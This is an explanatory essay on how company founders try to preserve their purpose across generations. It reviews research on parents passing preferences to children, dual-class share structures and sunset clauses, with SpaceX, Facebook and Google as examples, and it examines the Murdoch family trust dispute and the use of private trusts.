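
There is some evidence that parents' effort makes children more like them. *Parental Involvement and the Intergenerational Transmission of Economic Preferences* (Zumbuehl, Dohmen and Pfann, 2021) used the same German survey and found that parents who were more involved in raising their children had children with attitudes closer to their own, at least for attitudes with no obviously best level. In Italy, *Intergenerational Transmission of Preferences and Parental Behaviours* (2024) found that patience passed more strongly to children aged 14 to 20 when parents shared financial information with them.

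Chowdhury and colleagues found no significant relation between parenting style and children's preferences in Bangladesh, but they tested whether children of warm or strict parents were more patient or more generous, not whether those children were more like their parents. Their result therefore doesn't contradict the other two studies. None of the three assigned parents to behave differently, so they can't rule out that parents find it easier to spend time and talk about money with a child who already thinks as they do.

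Children may also resemble their parents partly because of genes, which a founder cannot pass on more faithfully by trying harder. Neither the German nor the Bangladeshi study could separate the effect of genes from that of upbringing, although Chowdhury and colleagues concluded that genes alone could not explain their results.

German reunification offers a better test, because it changed the economy and the schools but not anyone's genes. Doepke and Klasing (2026), in *Preparing Kids for Capitalism*, found that the correlation between parents' and children's risk tolerance fell by more than a third among East German families after reunification, while the correlations for trust and patience rose. If families had lost influence overall, all three correlations should have fallen. Doepke and Klasing suggest that the state's withdrawal left more of the upbringing to parents, who deliberately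 taught their children to be more willing to take risks than they were themselves because a market economy would reward it.

If they are right, some of the low correlations reflect what parents wanted rather than a failure to pass on their values. Their account also differs from imperfect empathy, because these parents cared how their children would fare in a changed world as well as whether the children shared their values. A founder may be similarly divided, wanting her son to keep an unprofitable promise to the workforce but also to prosper, and he will probably learn something from both wishes.

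### Founders and their heirs

Risk tolerance and patience are not purposes, so an heir could match his mother exactly on both and still sell the newspaper she founded to keep a town informed. The most useful study would ask founders what their company is for, ask their heirs the same question years later, and compare the answers. Very little research of this kind seems to exist.

Founders often want their successors to keep the firm's early traditions and core values, according to *Institutional carriers of values*, a study of family businesses. Evidence on what happens to those values comes mostly from small sets of interviews. *Family values*, from the business school IESE, describes 23 interviews with eight Austrian business families and concludes that values endure only when each generation reformulates them through dialogue and friction. *From 'Passing Down' to 'Building Up'* similarly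 argues that values change through everyday contact between generations, without any deliberate effort to transmit them.

This fits the finding that talking about money helps parents pass on patience. But a sample of eight families that are all still in business can't show how they differ from families whose values died out. "Reformulate" is also a favorable term, since it covers drift as well as sensible adaptation.

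### Picking among several children

A founder can have several children, watch them for decades and hand over to the one who cares most about her purpose. Siblings differ enough to make this worthwhile. If the correlation between them is about 0.32, as Chowdhury and colleagues found for patience and risk-taking, roughly two-thirds of the variation among children is between siblings in the same family.

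In the earlier example, the founder's children averaged 0.6 standard deviations above the mean. If she could identify the most committed of three, that child would average about 1.3. If the family repeated this choice in every generation, commitment would level off at about one standard deviation above the mean instead of fading to it, because each selection would make up for what the previous handover had lost.

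Selection requires good judgement, though. If the founder's impressions correlated only 0.5 with her children's real commitment, selection would add half as much, and the line would settle at about 0.5. Knowing her children for years should improve her impressions, but they know what she hopes to see and what they stand to inherit, so they have reason to exaggerate their commitment. She also has few candidates, and choosing the most committed one limits her ability to choose an able manager, which the company needs too.

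A family's commitment to its founder's purpose holds steady across generations only if every heir chooses the child who best fits that purpose. An heir who is half as committed as the founder may sincerely prefer the child most like himself, and by then the founder will not be there to overrule him.

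## Keeping control through shares with extra votes

A founder who doubts that her children or managers will pursue her purpose can keep the deciding vote herself. But a growing company needs money, and selling shares to raise it normally means selling votes too. A company with dual-class shares issues two kinds of stock, one with more votes per share than the other. The founder can then sell the low-vote shares and keep control by holding the high-vote ones.

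### The arithmetic of extra votes

A share gives its owner a claim on the company's profits, which economists call cash-flow rights, and a say in electing its directors. If every share has one vote, a founder needs more than half the shares to be sure of winning. Now suppose each of her shares carries k votes and everyone else's carries one. If she owns a fraction s of all the shares, her fraction of the votes is

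ks / (ks + 1 − s),

which is more than half whenever s is greater than 1/(k + 1). With ten votes per founder share, she needs just over one-eleventh of the equity, or about 9.1%.

| Founder's share of the equity | Her votes at 1 per share | At 10 per share | At 20 per share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 34% | 51% |
| 10% | 10% | 53% | 69% |
| 20% | 20% | 71% | 83% |
| 40% | 40% | 87% | 93% |

The rocket and satellite company SpaceX went public this way in June 2026, raising more than $85 billion. The Class A shares it sold to the public carry one vote each, and its Class B shares carry ten. *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms* (Adams and Ferreira, 2026) puts Elon Musk's cash-flow rights at about 42% and his votes at more than 80%. SpaceX's *Prospectus for the public offering to retail investors* (2026) puts his votes at about 83.6%, and its share counts imply a somewhat larger economic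 stake, close to half.

Class B shares become Class A shares when their owner transfers them. On the prospectus's figures, Musk could therefore sell about three-quarters of his holding and still have a majority of all votes, even if the other Class B owners kept their shares. Class B holders can also elect a majority of the directors for as long as any Class B share exists. The other Class B owners hold less than a tenth of that class, so Musk could outvote them and choose most of the board with only about 4% of the company's shares.

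SpaceX's filing also states that only the Class B holders can remove him from his positions. Wang and Binnie reported for Reuters that boards of dual-class companies usually keep the formal power to dismiss a chief executive, even where the founder's votes would decide the outcome.

A founder who wants this protection has to arrange it early. Since 1994, US stock exchanges have let companies go public with several classes of shares, but they do not let a listed company reduce its existing shareholders' votes.

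### Older defences

Dual-class shares are one of several legal arrangements, called entrenchment devices, that make the people in control of a company hard to remove. With a staggered board, shareholders elect only some of the directors each year, typically a third, so a challenger has to win two annual elections to get a majority. A poison pill lets all the other shareholders buy new stock at a discount if anyone acquires more than a set stake, which makes a hostile takeover prohibitively expensive.

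In a pyramid, each company controls the one below it. If a founder owns just over half of one company, which owns just over half of a second, which owns just over half of a third, she controls the third with about an eighth of its cash-flow rights.

Staggered boards and poison pills delay or deter an outsider, but they don't give the founder votes, so shareholders who keep voting against her directors will eventually win. Kim and Michaely (2019), in *Sticking around Too Long?*, therefore consider dual-class shares the stronger defence. Libson and Hannes, as summarised by Adams and Ferreira, think dual-class shares have become more popular for this reason. Large investors have pressed established companies to give up staggered boards and poison pills, and activist funds now try to win board seats instead of buying whole companies.

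Adams and Ferreira compiled data on US companies' initial public offerings (IPOs), the first sales of their shares to the public. The proportion of these companies with unequal votes per share rose from about 10% in 2000 to about 35% in 2025. Most of the growth came from companies backed by venture capital, and since 2015 technology companies have been much more likely than others to choose this dual-class structure. Founders ran 47% of the dual-class companies at the time of the IPO and 38% of the others.

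Founders may have become better able to insist on keeping control. In a study that Adams and Ferreira review, Aggarwal and colleagues found that founders kept more control when private investors had more money to offer, because a founder who can raise money privately has less need to go public on other people's terms. Adams and Ferreira point out that this doesn't explain why founders use their bargaining power to get votes rather than a higher share price.

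### The founder's vision

Founders usually say they need control to carry out a long-term plan that outsiders might not understand. Musk made this argument in 2025 about Tesla, which has only one class of shares. He told investors that he did not "feel comfortable building a robot army here" if shareholders could then oust him.

A model by Chemmanur and Jiao, also reviewed by Adams and Ferreira, shows how the argument could be right. A founder chooses between a project that shows good results quickly and a more valuable one that looks disappointing at first. If shareholders can remove her, weak early results may set off a fight for control, so she picks the quick project. Extra votes free her to pick the more valuable one, but they also allow a founder without talent to stop trying.

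*The Dynamic Trade-Off of Dual-Class Shares* (Kim, Levit and Michaely, 2026) gives a different reason for protecting a founder from being replaced, which doesn't require investors to misunderstand anything. A founder puts years of work into a company, and much of that work would be worth little anywhere else. Once she has done it, shareholders could benefit from replacing her with someone who takes fewer perks. She can foresee this, so she works less hard. Shareholders would be better off promising to keep her, but with one vote per share they can't make the promise binding.

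In the model, the founder's early effort determines the company's cash flow, which then grows steadily. If nobody can dismiss her, she diverts a fraction of it to herself that increases over time:

b(t) = φ(1 − e^(−τt)).

Here φ is the largest fraction she will take, and τ measures how quickly she becomes entrenched. A dual-class company therefore starts with a higher cash flow than an otherwise identical single-class company but loses a growing share of it.

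Suppose the extra votes make the founder work hard enough to add 20% to cash flow, φ is also 20%, τ is 0.1 per year, and investors' discount rate is five percentage points above the company's growth rate. The dual-class shares would start 4% above the single-class ones, be level with them after about seven years and end up 4% below. These figures are illustrative, but they show how a premium can become a discount without any decline in the founder's ability.

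### The case against

Extra votes protect a founder whether she is right, wrong or enriching herself. The legal scholars Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel argue that the balance of benefits and harms worsens with time. *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation* (Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste, 2022) summarizes Bebchuk and Kastiel's reasoning. The founder's special contribution matters less once she has carried out her original idea and the company has matured. Meanwhile, she usually sells shares to diversify her wealth but keeps most of her votes.

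Selling shares weakens a founder's reasons to behave well. A founder with 40% of the equity bears 40 cents of every dollar the company wastes on her, while one with 10% bears only 10 cents. Selling also weakens her reasons to give up control. If switching to equal votes would make the company worth $1 billion more, the founder with 40% would gain $400 million and the one with 10% would gain $100 million. The founder with 10% would refuse the switch if being in charge were worth more than $100 million to her, however much the other shareholders lost.

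Institutional investors make the simpler objection that shareholders should have votes in proportion to the money they supply. In a letter to SpaceX, *Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering* (2026), the Council of Institutional Investors accepted that founder-led companies can create great value. But it asked for one vote per share or, failing that, a sunset clause that would end the extra votes after a set time.

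A visionary founder might also get much of the freedom she wants without extra votes. Adams and Ferreira describe a model by Jiang and Laux in which a board loyal to shareholders often lets a chief executive with a strong vision go ahead even when it thinks she is wrong, because overruling her would destroy her motivation. Extra votes protect the founder in the cases where the board would otherwise overrule her. Whether that is good for the company depends on how often she is right in those cases, which the theory can't determine.

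### What happens to the company's value

Several older studies found that investors valued dual-class companies less than others. But the dual-class companies of the 1990s were often family or media businesses, so the comparison partly reflected differences between industries and owners.

Cremers and colleagues studied 695 US companies that went public with dual-class shares between 1980 and 2019. They matched 563 of them to single-class companies in the same industry that had gone public within two years of them and had broadly similar assets. If several companies met these criteria, the researchers chose the one with the closest profitability. They measured value by Tobin's q, which compares a company's market value with the book value of its assets.

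At the end of the IPO year, average q was 3.20 for the dual-class companies and 2.81 for their matches, a premium of 14%. The premium then faded and became a discount about seven to nine years after the IPO. In regressions that adjusted for other differences, q was about 0.2 lower for mature dual-class companies than for their matches. The early premium does not appear in simple averages across all companies, where dual-class companies had a lower q at every age.

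The details fit the argument about founders reasonably well. The early premium was concentrated in dual-class companies whose founders still held a leading position and were no older than 49 at the IPO, and these companies also had the steepest later fall. Insiders' average share of the equity dropped from 44% to about 35% within four years, while the gap between their votes and their equity grew from 15 percentage points at the IPO to 23 eight years later. In companies where this gap had widened, q fell by about 0.5 relative to single-class companies. The fall at the other dual-class companies was less than half as large and not statistically significant.

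Even close matching can't show that the votes caused the pattern. Investors may have been unusually enthusiastic about certain companies, which would explain both their high valuations and their founders' ability to demand extra votes. The premium would then fade along with the enthusiasm. Cremers and colleagues found similar sales growth in the two groups over the first three years, which counts against the idea that the dual-class companies had better prospects. But they acknowledge that they can't rule out such explanations.

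Kim and Michaely found a similar pattern among 920 dual-class companies from 1971 to 2015. Those listed for less than 12 years were worth about 9% more than comparable single-class companies, but they lost this advantage as they aged. Their profit margins and labour productivity also fell behind, and they became slower to cut investment and jobs in bad times. The slower cuts could come from a founder who won't close a failing division because she built it, or from one who sincerely believes it will recover.

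The 2026 paper by Kim, Levit and Michaely replaces that study, so the two don't count as separate confirmations. Its design is stronger because it follows companies that changed their structure. About 230 single-class companies adopted dual-class shares, and about 350 dual-class companies gave them up. The researchers compared each group with companies that kept their existing structure, before and after the change. Before the change, the companies that switched and those that didn't had followed parallel trends in value and patents.

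When a company adopted dual-class shares, its q rose by 0.21 relative to the comparison group. The gain began to shrink after about five years and was essentially gone after ten. Share prices rose by an average of 2.9% when companies listed for 12 years or less announced the change. The reaction to older companies was 3.5 percentage points lower, and so slightly negative.

Companies still choose when to make such a change, and a founder might make it when she privately expects several good years. Parallel trends before the change can't rule that out. A separate test, based on differences between stock exchanges' rules in the early 1980s, partly addresses the problem and found a rise of similar size.

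The 2019 study found that dual-class companies' innovation slowed more with age. In the newer study, however, companies that adopted dual-class shares produced more heavily cited patents, and this gain outlasted the gain in market value. A founder who cared mainly about inventing things might consider that a success.

Evidence from 1930s Belgium supports the same conclusion. The Brussels stock exchange marked dual-class companies with one asterisk if they had the structure from the start and two if they had adopted it later, and in 1934 Belgium abolished the structure. Adams and Ferreira report that Moortgat and colleagues found that investors in the late adopters reacted badly to the asterisks and well to abolition. Investors in companies that had the structure from the start hardly reacted to the asterisks and were slightly unhappy about abolition. However, a company that adopted the structure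 late was not necessarily an old company.

Adams and Ferreira still consider the evidence on value inconclusive, partly because a founder with many more votes than shares differs from other owners in having both a lot of power and a small economic stake. In several studies, the small stake seems to explain the harm better than the votes do. They also cite research by Anderson and colleagues in which founding families controlled 89% of dual-class companies. Public investors in those companies earned about 2.5 percentage points a year more than investors in single-class companies without family control. The higher return may compensate them for the risk of having no say, in which case people who bought at a low share price did not necessarily lose out.

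The best-supported pattern is an early premium that fades, but its cause remains uncertain. A founder may also accept a discount to keep something they want, such as an expensive research laboratory that investors would close.

### How long chief executives stay

If extra votes entrench founders, founders who have them should keep their jobs longer. To test this, Adams and Ferreira estimated a chief executive's chance of still being in office each year after the IPO. This let them include chief executives who were still serving. Counting only those who had left would give a misleading answer, because it omits the ones most likely to be entrenched.

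In the first ten years after the IPO, chief executives who were in post at the IPO could expect to serve 6.24 years at dual-class companies and 6.53 at single-class ones. For founders, the difference was seven weeks, with an uncertainty range from six months shorter at dual-class companies to nine months longer. Founders served about 1.1 years longer than other chief executives at both kinds of company. Long tenure therefore seems more closely linked to being a founder than to having extra votes.

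Adams and Ferreira describe a study by Aran, Broughman and Pollman (2025) of why chief executives leave. The study matched each of 79 dual-class companies, mostly founder-led technology businesses, to two single-class companies.

| | Dual-class | Single-class |
|---|---|---|
| Median time from IPO to the chief executive's departure | 5.6 years | 4.4 years |
| Companies acquired | 16% | 32% |
| Yearly chance of a departure without a sale of the company | 7.0% | 7.6% |
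| Departures attributed to poor performance | 66% | 59% |

Chief executives at dual-class companies lasted longer, but only because their companies were acquired less often. Their boards replaced them about as often as boards at other companies replaced theirs, and were no more tolerant of poor results. The study included only 79 dual-class companies, so it could have missed moderate differences. A study of IPOs in the 1990s found slightly fewer departures at dual-class companies and a weaker link between departures and performance, so the newer result may not apply to older family businesses.

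These findings rule out the simplest account, in which extra votes keep a failing chief executive in the job for decades. But founders may still be in control, because a founder can hire someone else as chief executive and keep her votes. Cremers and colleagues counted any leadership role, including a board seat. Of the founders who held a top position at the IPO, 88% at dual-class companies still had a leadership role eight years later, compared with 76% at single-class ones. A founder may be more willing to let someone else run the company if she knows she can dismiss them.

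### How extra votes can make a transfer easier

Extra votes might even help a better manager take over. In the theory of Ferreira, Ornelas and Turner (2015), which Adams and Ferreira explain, only the founder knows how much the company is worth under her management, and a rival who wants control has to buy her shares.

Suppose the company would be worth 100 under the rival. Under the founder it is worth somewhere between 60 and 120, and the rival considers every value in that range equally likely. He should take over whenever the company is worth less than 100 under her. But if he can make only one offer for her shares, his most profitable offer values the company at 80. A founder whose company is worth 90 under her will refuse, though both would gain at a price of 95. Half of the worthwhile takeovers fail for this reason.

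Now suppose she can hand over her votes and keep her shares. If the company is worth 90 under her, her shares gain value when he takes over, and if it is worth 110, they lose value. So she has no reason to bluff, and she agrees exactly when he would do better. In practice the new controller needs to own some shares too, or he may run the company for his own benefit. Dual-class shares come close to this arrangement, because control can change hands along with a fairly small part of the equity.

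At, Burkart and Lee reached a similar conclusion for companies with many small shareholders. A bidder who needs to buy fewer shares to win control loses less by overpaying, so more takeovers go ahead. Some of the extra takeovers may be harmful, so in their model it is best to separate votes from ownership only to a limited extent.

The evidence on whether this happens is mixed. Bauguess, Slovin and Sushka followed 142 established US companies that switched to dual-class shares between 1978 and 1998. About half had been acquired by 2004, the same rate as among similar single-class companies. In the newer sample studied by Aran and colleagues, buyers acquired dual-class companies half as often as single-class ones. Easily transferred votes make little difference if the founder doesn't want to sell.

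In its simplest form, the theory also assumes that the founder cares only about the value of her shares, so she would give control to whoever would make the company most valuable. A founder who started a newspaper to keep a town informed worries about doing this, because that person might turn the newspaper into a property business.

### What the votes do for the founder's goal

A founder with enough votes can protect her goal effectively while she is active. Investors can't force her to drop it, and she can replace a hired manager who drifts away from it. In the earlier model of repeated handovers, she would be the checker, and nobody knows the original goal better. If she repairs 80% of the losses, as in that example, about 94% of the goal remains after three managers. When someone else receives her votes, that handover has no such checker and would lose more of the goal than the previous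 three together.

Her control might also affect who is available to succeed her. Van den Steen's work on leadership, which Adams and Ferreira discuss, suggests that a leader with a strong vision attracts and keeps employees who share it. If extra votes convince those employees that she will stay, she may have better successors to choose from. Adams and Ferreira list the effect of dual-class shares on founders' ability to carry out their visions among the open research questions.

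This indirect benefit would come from the people she recruited. The votes themselves aren't tied to her purpose and would protect her just as well if she abandoned it. Their next holder may want something quite different, and if he receives enough of them with their extra power intact, the investors won't be able to remove him either.

Dual-class shares therefore partly support the claim that ability and motivation are enough. They let a capable founder stay in charge of a company worth far more than she could afford to own outright. She can then postpone the handover for as long as she can work, but the shares don't make her successor any more likely to share her goal.

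## What happens to a founder's votes after the founder

Extra votes are attached to the shares, so they don't automatically end when the founder retires, falls ill or dies. What happens to them depends on the company's charter, the founding document that sets out the rights of each class of shares. Many charters contain a sunset clause, which converts high-vote shares into ordinary one-vote shares after a set time or event.

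If a founder owns 20% of her company through shares with ten votes each, converting them to one-vote shares would cut her votes from about 71% of the total to 20%. The table shows what would happen to her extra votes under four kinds of charter.

| Charter terms | She retires but keeps her shares | She loses mental capacity | She sells to an outsider | She dies and leaves her shares to her daughter |
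|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sunset | Remain | Remain | Go to the buyer | Go to the daughter |
| Conversion on transfer, except to family | Remain | Remain | End | Go to the daughter |
| Conversion on any transfer, death or incapacity | Remain | End | End | End |
| The same, plus conversion on departure | End | End | End | End |

Conversion can also give control to someone else. Suppose two founders each own 10% of a company, and their shares carry ten votes each while all other shares carry one. Each founder has about 36% of the votes. When one dies and her shares convert to one vote each, the total number of votes falls, and the survivor has about 53% without buying anything.

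Other sunsets depend on a date or on how many high-vote shares are left. *Sunrise, Sunset* (Winden, 2018) surveyed the charters of 139 dual-class companies listed in the US. Of these, 48 had a dilution sunset, which ends the extra votes when high-vote shares fall below a set fraction of all shares. Just over half of the 48 set the threshold at 10%, which takes very little control from a founder, because a class with ten votes per share would lose its majority at 9.1% anyway.

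### How heirs can inherit control

Under Facebook's *Restated Certificate of Incorporation* (2012), each Class B share carries ten votes and becomes a one-vote Class A share when its owner transfers it. The exceptions allow a family to keep the votes indefinitely:

1. An owner can give the shares to a spouse, parent, grandparent, descendant or sibling, or to a sibling's descendant. A trust for these relatives can also hold them, and so can the owner's estate after a death.
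2. Whoever receives the shares in this way gets the same status under the charter as the original owner.
3. The new owner can therefore pass the shares to his own relatives on the same terms, and they can do the same.

Mark Zuckerberg couldn't give his Class B shares to a son-in-law without converting them, but he could give them to a daughter, who could then leave them to her husband. A relative adopted as an adult doesn't count as family, so he also couldn't pass on unconverted shares by adopting a capable manager, as is done in Japan.

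A charity that receives Class B shares directly must agree that they will convert when the donor dies, although a trust for a charity's benefit can keep the votes. The founder's children don't have to accept that condition. The charter also defines the company's purpose as any lawful activity, so heirs would receive the votes without instructions about how to use them.

In 2016 Facebook proposed to end all the extra votes three years after Zuckerberg's death, and also if he resigned from the company's leadership or was dismissed for cause. Winden explains that these terms were part of a plan to issue non-voting shares. Shareholders challenged the plan in court, and the company withdrew the whole plan in 2017. When Facebook became Meta in 2021, it changed only the name in its charter, according to H2O's *Amended & Restated Certificate of Incorporation of Meta Platforms, Inc*, part of an online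 law casebook.

Google chose much stricter terms when it went public in 2004. Its founders could not pass high-vote shares to relatives without converting them to low-vote shares. They could put shares in a trust only if they personally kept control of the votes.

### The terms companies choose

More than half of the companies Winden surveyed, 74 of 139, had no effective sunset, including those whose sunsets had exceptions or thresholds that made them nearly meaningless. The proportion was 80% among companies that went public before 2000 and 40% among later ones.

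Time-based sunsets appeared in 25 charters and took effect after five to 28 years, most often ten. Sunsets triggered by death or incapacity were rare before 2000, but 57% of the surveyed companies that listed between 2010 and 2017 had one. Most applied only to the shares of the person who died. Some had large loopholes. At the games company Zynga, the founder's death would have converted his own shares but not those he had already transferred to permitted recipients.

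Only three companies ended the extra votes when the founder stopped running the business. One of them, the investment bank Moelis & Company, would also remove its founder's extra votes if he committed certain crimes.

Lawyers seem to have influenced who would inherit control. Clients of Wilson Sonsini, which advised Google, mostly adopted strict terms like Google's for transfers and deaths. Clients of Fenwick & West, which advised Facebook, usually let families keep the votes. Both firms are based in Silicon Valley. Clients of the same firm differed more over time-based sunsets, which suggests that founders and their investors paid closer attention to those.

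### Whether sunsets work

Kim and Michaely examined 373 dual-class companies that went public between 1994 and 2015. About two-thirds had some kind of sunset, but most sunsets depended on insiders transferring their shares or letting their combined stake fall below a threshold. Of the 224 companies with these sunsets, 37 had moved to equal votes, only eight of them because of the sunset. Time-based sunsets were much rarer but worked better. Seventeen companies had chosen a date that had since passed. Nine of them had moved to equal votes because of it, three had done so for other reasons, and five had left the stock market before the date.

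Kim and Michaely call most sunsets ineffective because a founder who wants to keep control can avoid triggering them. That is a fair judgement for investors who want a change while the founder is alive, but it is less informative about what happens after her death, since these companies had been public for less than 25 years and many of their founders were probably still alive. A transfer rule with no family exception could have no effect for decades and then end the founder's control when she died.

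Liang, Park and Zhang (2022), in *Riding off into the Sunset*, compared the market value of companies with and without sunsets. Their sample contained 2,061 US companies that went public between 1996 and 2019, of which 190 had dual-class shares. Among the dual-class companies, 88% had a transfer sunset, 22% had a time-based sunset, and 23% had a sunset triggered by the founder's death, incapacity or departure.

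Dual-class companies with either of the two rarer kinds of sunset had a Tobin's q about 0.4 higher than the other dual-class companies. When Liang and colleagues separated the types, only sunsets triggered by death, incapacity or departure were clearly associated with higher value. Most of these founders had not yet left, so the result mainly reflects investors' expectations rather than how companies performed afterwards.

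Companies with better prospects might also choose different terms. Liang and colleagues therefore used the same method as the Danish study of family successions, with two instruments in place of the first child's sex:

- **The founder's ancestry.** They traced each founder's surname to a country and used survey answers from that country about whether people should obey superiors they disagree with. Their idea was that founders from more hierarchical cultures would be keener to keep control, and so more likely to choose dual-class shares.
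- **The company's lawyers.** They recorded whether a Silicon Valley law firm had handled the public offering, because such firms write sunsets into charters more often.

Both instruments have serious weaknesses. The link between ancestry and dual-class shares was significant only at the 10% level. A surname is a rough guide to someone's culture, and any culture that makes founders want control may also affect how they manage.

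The link between law firms and sunsets was stronger, but the law-firm instrument may reflect something other than the effect of sunsets. A prominent law firm may attract better companies or improve other parts of the charter. The instrument also combines Wilson Sonsini and Fenwick & West, two firms whose clients often chose opposite rules on inheritance. Using it raised the estimated benefit of the two rarer kinds of sunset to about 1.5, nearly four times the ordinary estimate. Transfer sunsets also appeared valuable, although Liang and colleagues argue that they do little to restrain a founder.

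A single instrument can't separate the effects of three kinds of sunset, so the finding about sunsets triggered by a founder's death, incapacity or departure rests on the ordinary comparison, which includes only 44 companies with such sunsets. The finding is a reason to study these sunsets further, but it is weak evidence that adding one would make a company more valuable.

If extra votes give a founder a reason to work harder, as Kim and colleagues argue, a sunset has the drawback of weakening that reason. Companies without sunsets lost value for a time when they gave up their extra votes, but companies with sunsets hardly changed in value when they did so. Kim and colleagues suggest that founders with sunsets already had weaker incentives, so giving up the votes made less difference. Investors may also have seen the change coming and already allowed for it. Kim and colleagues drop Kim and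 Michaely's clear support for time-based sunsets and call the policy implications "not clear-cut".

The patent results in Liang and colleagues also suggest a drawback to sunsets. Dual-class companies with sunsets filed more patents than those without, but later inventors cited those patents less. An inventor-founder might regard that as a loss even if her shares were worth more.

### The Murdoch family trust

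Rupert Murdoch's family controls two companies, Fox Corp, which owns Fox News, and News Corp, which owns *The Wall Street Journal*. Winden lists News Corp among the companies whose high-vote shares keep their votes no matter who receives them, so its charter did not prevent Murdoch's heirs from taking over his votes. Control depended on the terms of a family trust, which held about 40% of the votes in each company.

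Beyer (2024), in *Professor Explains Legal Background Behind Murdoch Trust Dispute*, writes that Murdoch set up the trust during the divorce from his second wife. It was irrevocable, so he couldn't simply cancel it. After his death, his children Prudence, Elisabeth, Lachlan and James were to share control equally. The Centre for Media Transition (2025) notes that his two youngest daughters, Grace and Chloe, were in the trust but had no voting rights.

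With equal votes, any three of the four siblings could overrule the fourth. Murdoch wanted Lachlan, who broadly shares his politics, to be in charge, so in 2023 he tried to change the trust. The Associated Press (2024) described the aim as keeping Fox News conservative. According to Fortune (2024), Murdoch argued that Lachlan's control was also in the other children's financial interests.

Prudence, Elisabeth and James opposed him, and the family testified behind closed doors in a Nevada court in September 2024. That December the probate commissioner, Edmund Gorman, ruled against Murdoch. His decision is sealed, but *The New York Times* obtained a copy, and other outlets based their reports on it. Gorman found that Murdoch and Lachlan had acted in "bad faith" and called the plan a "carefully crafted charade" to make Lachlan's position permanent. Murdoch's lawyer said he would appeal, according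 to Bloomberg News' *Rupert Murdoch loses his fight to change family trust* (2024).

The family settled in September 2025. Prudence, Elisabeth and James agreed to leave the trust for about $1.1 billion each. Michigan Public (2025) reported that a new trust would replace the old one, with Lachlan in full control. Grace and Chloe would share equally in the money but still have no say.

The three departing siblings also agreed to sell their small personal holdings and not to buy back into the companies for a long time, according to TheWrap's *Murdochs Resolve Family Trust Succession Dispute, Ending Years-Long Legal Battle*. The trust now runs through 2050, when Lachlan will be in his late seventies.

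The original terms stopped Murdoch from taking away three of his children's future votes without their consent. This gave the children something valuable to sell, but it didn't preserve equal control once they were willing to sell it. After the attempt to rewrite the trust failed, they gave up those votes in return for $3.3 billion. The family also lost some votes, because shares were sold to help fund the payments. The sale raised less than half of the total and reduced the new trust's voting stake to about a third.

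Murdoch's success therefore partly supports the claim that an able and motivated principal can get his way, but he also needed enormous sums of money and the agreement of the three children he wanted to exclude. If one of them had valued a say in Fox News more than $1.1 billion, the plan could have failed. The reported terms protect Lachlan's control rather than the companies' politics. If Lachlan changes his mind about what Fox News should be, his siblings will no longer have the votes to stop him.

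### Binding one's later self

In the Murdoch case, it is hard to say which of the founder's wishes his successors should follow. If the trust was meant to treat four children equally, Murdoch was the one who drifted from its goal. But he may always have cared most about a conservative media group, in which case the trust was a mistake that he later tried to correct. Its terms may also have been a concession in the divorce rather than what he wanted at the time. Murdoch was still alive to explain what he had meant, but he would have been answering years later and with an interest in the outcome.

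A founder can bind her heirs without binding herself by keeping the right to change the terms while she is alive and making them permanent at her death. This works well if nobody else needs to rely on the terms. But a spouse who accepts a trust as part of a divorce will want terms the founder can't withdraw the following year, and a child who gives up another career to join the company may want the same. If the founder can change everything until she dies, whichever relative is looking after her may also pressure her to do so. Terms strict enough to protect her plan from that pressure will also stop her from improving it.

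Whether a founder should bind herself depends on how likely she is to damage her plan later, how likely she is to improve it, and how large each effect would be. Suppose she sees a 20% chance of damaging it and a 30% chance of learning something that improves it, such as that her favourite heir is dishonest. Binding herself makes sense only if the damage would be more than one and a half times as large as the improvement. If the same terms also restrain heirs she trusts less than herself, they may be worth accepting even when the damage would be smaller.

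Sunset clauses raise the same problem. Kim and Michaely point out that a founder could benefit from promising investors that she will give up her extra votes once the company matures, because the promise would make the company's shares more valuable. When the time comes, though, she will probably prefer to keep the votes. They also tend to become more valuable as a company ages, which makes the promise harder to keep by the time it falls due. Kim and colleagues studied companies whose high-vote and low-vote shares both trade on the stock market. After allowing for lasting differences between companies, they found that the premium for votes was 9.6 percentage points higher in the oldest quarter of companies than in the youngest.

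A founder who controls most of the votes may be able to change her own promise to give up her extra votes. Facebook's charter, for example, gives Class B holders, but not Class A holders, a veto over changes to the conversion rules. The promise would be more credible if ordinary shareholders could vote separately on whether the extra votes should continue. Kim and Michaely suggest holding such a vote every seven years.

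### Protecting investors or the founder's purpose

Investors may accept a founder's extra votes because they trust her judgement, but they have much less reason to trust an heir they have never seen run a company. Ending her extra votes when she leaves lets shareholders choose her successor and replace him if he does badly. It also protects them if she becomes too ill to run the company but still controls it. The Council of Institutional Investors would go further and end extra votes within seven years of a public offering unless each class of shareholders votes to extend them.

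In *The Problem of Sunsets*, Fisch and Davidoff Solomon consider a fixed time limit on a founder's control arbitrary. A founder might still be indispensable after seven years, or already be doing harm after three. A sunset that takes effect when she leaves better fits investors' reason for accepting her control. But it could encourage her to stay too long, because she would lose the votes if she retired.

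R Street Institute's *The Demonization of Dual Class Shares* argues against compulsory sunsets on the grounds that investors who value votes will pay less for shares without them, so the lower price compensates them in advance. This is a good answer to the complaint that founders cheat investors, provided that buyers understand the terms. But it doesn't solve the problem of an unsuitable heir running the company.

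A founder may also object that ending her extra votes abandons her purpose. Suppose the founder of the town newspaper has always accepted low profits. If her extra votes end when she dies, investors who want higher profits can combine to replace the directors or sell the paper. If her daughter inherits the extra votes, the daughter can block them. Since children resemble their parents at least a little, she is more likely than an average investor to care about the newspaper's purpose.

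Inheritance can also turn out worse, because an heir with a secure majority can abandon even a profitable purpose, which investors will usually keep. Family control is therefore most useful for a purpose that costs money, and only if the heir believes in it. Under either inheritance or conversion, whoever ends up with the votes has no legal duty to pursue the founder's goal. A founder who wants such a duty has to leave her shares to someone who must follow her instructions, such as the trustee of a trust written for that purpose.

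## Private trusts that bind later generations

To create a trust, a person called the settlor transfers property to a trustee, who must manage it under her terms for the people she wants to benefit, called the beneficiaries. For example, a newspaper's founder could leave her shares to a trustee and require him to vote against any sale of the paper. If he disobeyed, a beneficiary could take him to court.

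A founder usually can't enforce her instructions, even while she is alive. Cooper (2008), in *Empty Promises*, explains that a settlor who has signed the document and handed over the property generally has no standing to challenge the trustee in court. The beneficiaries do have standing, even when the instructions are meant to restrain them. If the trustee and all the beneficiaries would rather sell the newspaper, there may be no one with standing who wants to object.

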